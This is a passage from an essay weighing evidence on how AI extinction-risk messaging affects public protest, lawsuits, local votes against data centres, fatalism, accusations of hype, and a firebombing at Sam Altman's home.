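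A second London march, on 5 December, offers a rough comparison. Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug led hundreds of people from the BBC to Downing Street, much the same route as PauseAI's. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage and didn't mention extinction. If present harms always drew more people, this march should have been larger than PauseAI's. The comparison shows at most that they don't always do so, because the organisers, dates and publicity differed, and some placards on the day read "Stop AI before it stops us".

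The evidence for extinction messages is more mixed elsewhere. On 12 November, four American organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them developing new models. Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) reports that the complaint cites the companies' own statements that AI could someday destroy humanity. Those statements have therefore been useful to the companies' opponents, but this doesn't show that they persuade the public, since a lawsuit needs only a few plaintiffs and their lawyers. The plaintiffs also didn't rely on extinction alone. Their complaint opens with the hacking incidents, and the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) stresses bioweapons and cyberattacks.

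The clearest victories had little to do with extinction. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire, and CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Unlike most requests to pause AI, these campaigns addressed a local harm, had a fixed voting date and sought a result that binding local rules could deliver. They are good evidence that this kind of request can succeed, but they don't show that the voters fear extinction or would support a pause, and some may be happy for the data centre to be built in another county.

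### AI fatalism

Fatalism about AI can mean believing that companies will build superintelligence whatever anyone does, or that it will kill us whatever anyone does. A climate writer can answer "nothing can prevent it" with physics, because lower emissions always mean less warming. A writer on AI has no equivalent answer, because whether governments can agree to stop is a political question, and whether anyone can make superintelligence safe is an unsolved technical one. That writer can fairly say that neither belief has been proved, but not that science refutes them.

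Even very pessimistic people often want others to keep trying. In a 2022 post about dying "with dignity", Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem, but he measured dignity by how much people improve the odds of survival. Miller is more hopeful and expects humanity to survive because people will realise the danger and stop.

Most people do little about AI extinction risk, which could mean that alarm breeds resignation. But their use of chatbots is poor evidence of despair, since one person's refusal would change nothing. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes someone who reads that AI may kill everyone and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email. It also cites a YouGov poll for Yahoo in which most Americans thought AI likely to destroy humanity and 85 percent of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Better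 evidence of powerlessness comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who found that people in five countries tended to see AI as something that happens to them. But these people were often thinking about jobs and relationships, so extinction warnings may not be the cause.

However, most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. People who had given up would have less reason to say so, though answering a pollster takes little effort. A better test would be to ask people whether it is already too late to prevent an AI catastrophe, then check whether those who say yes take less action than equally worried people who say no.

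### Hype, panic and violence

Some critics think extinction talk is advertising. Tenbarge describes a billionaire campaign to profit from people's panic, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. The companies do have a motive, because investors may be drawn to a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world. Coxon anticipated this charge, saying that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone down their fears in public (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

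A marketing motive can't easily explain why academics with nothing to sell signed the 2023 statement, but it could explain why some executives did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized its safety practices, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees a risk that some are too close to the companies to propose remedies that would really hurt them. Campaigners could make their warnings hard to mistake for advertising by also calling for rules that the companies would find expensive.

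The charge of panic is weaker. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) calls the September protests a panic, but a rally of 1,000 people is not one, and the person who goes back to her chatbot is evidence against it. Campaigners do pay for some of the alarm, as the creator schemes show, and they should disclose this.

The most serious charge against doom messages is that they lead to violence. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It also reports that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". The posts suggest that the alleged attacker knew of the book, but they don't show that it caused the attack, and Lehane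 has an interest in discrediting the company's critics.

Violence is still a concern even if almost all of a campaign's audience is peaceful. If a message drove one reader in ten million to violence, someone might die, and no experiment would detect the effect. A person who believes that everyone is about to be killed and that no lawful action can help has an obvious motive for a desperate act. That gives campaigners another reason to explain what lawful action could achieve and to condemn violence plainly, although no study has tested whether doing so prevents attacks.
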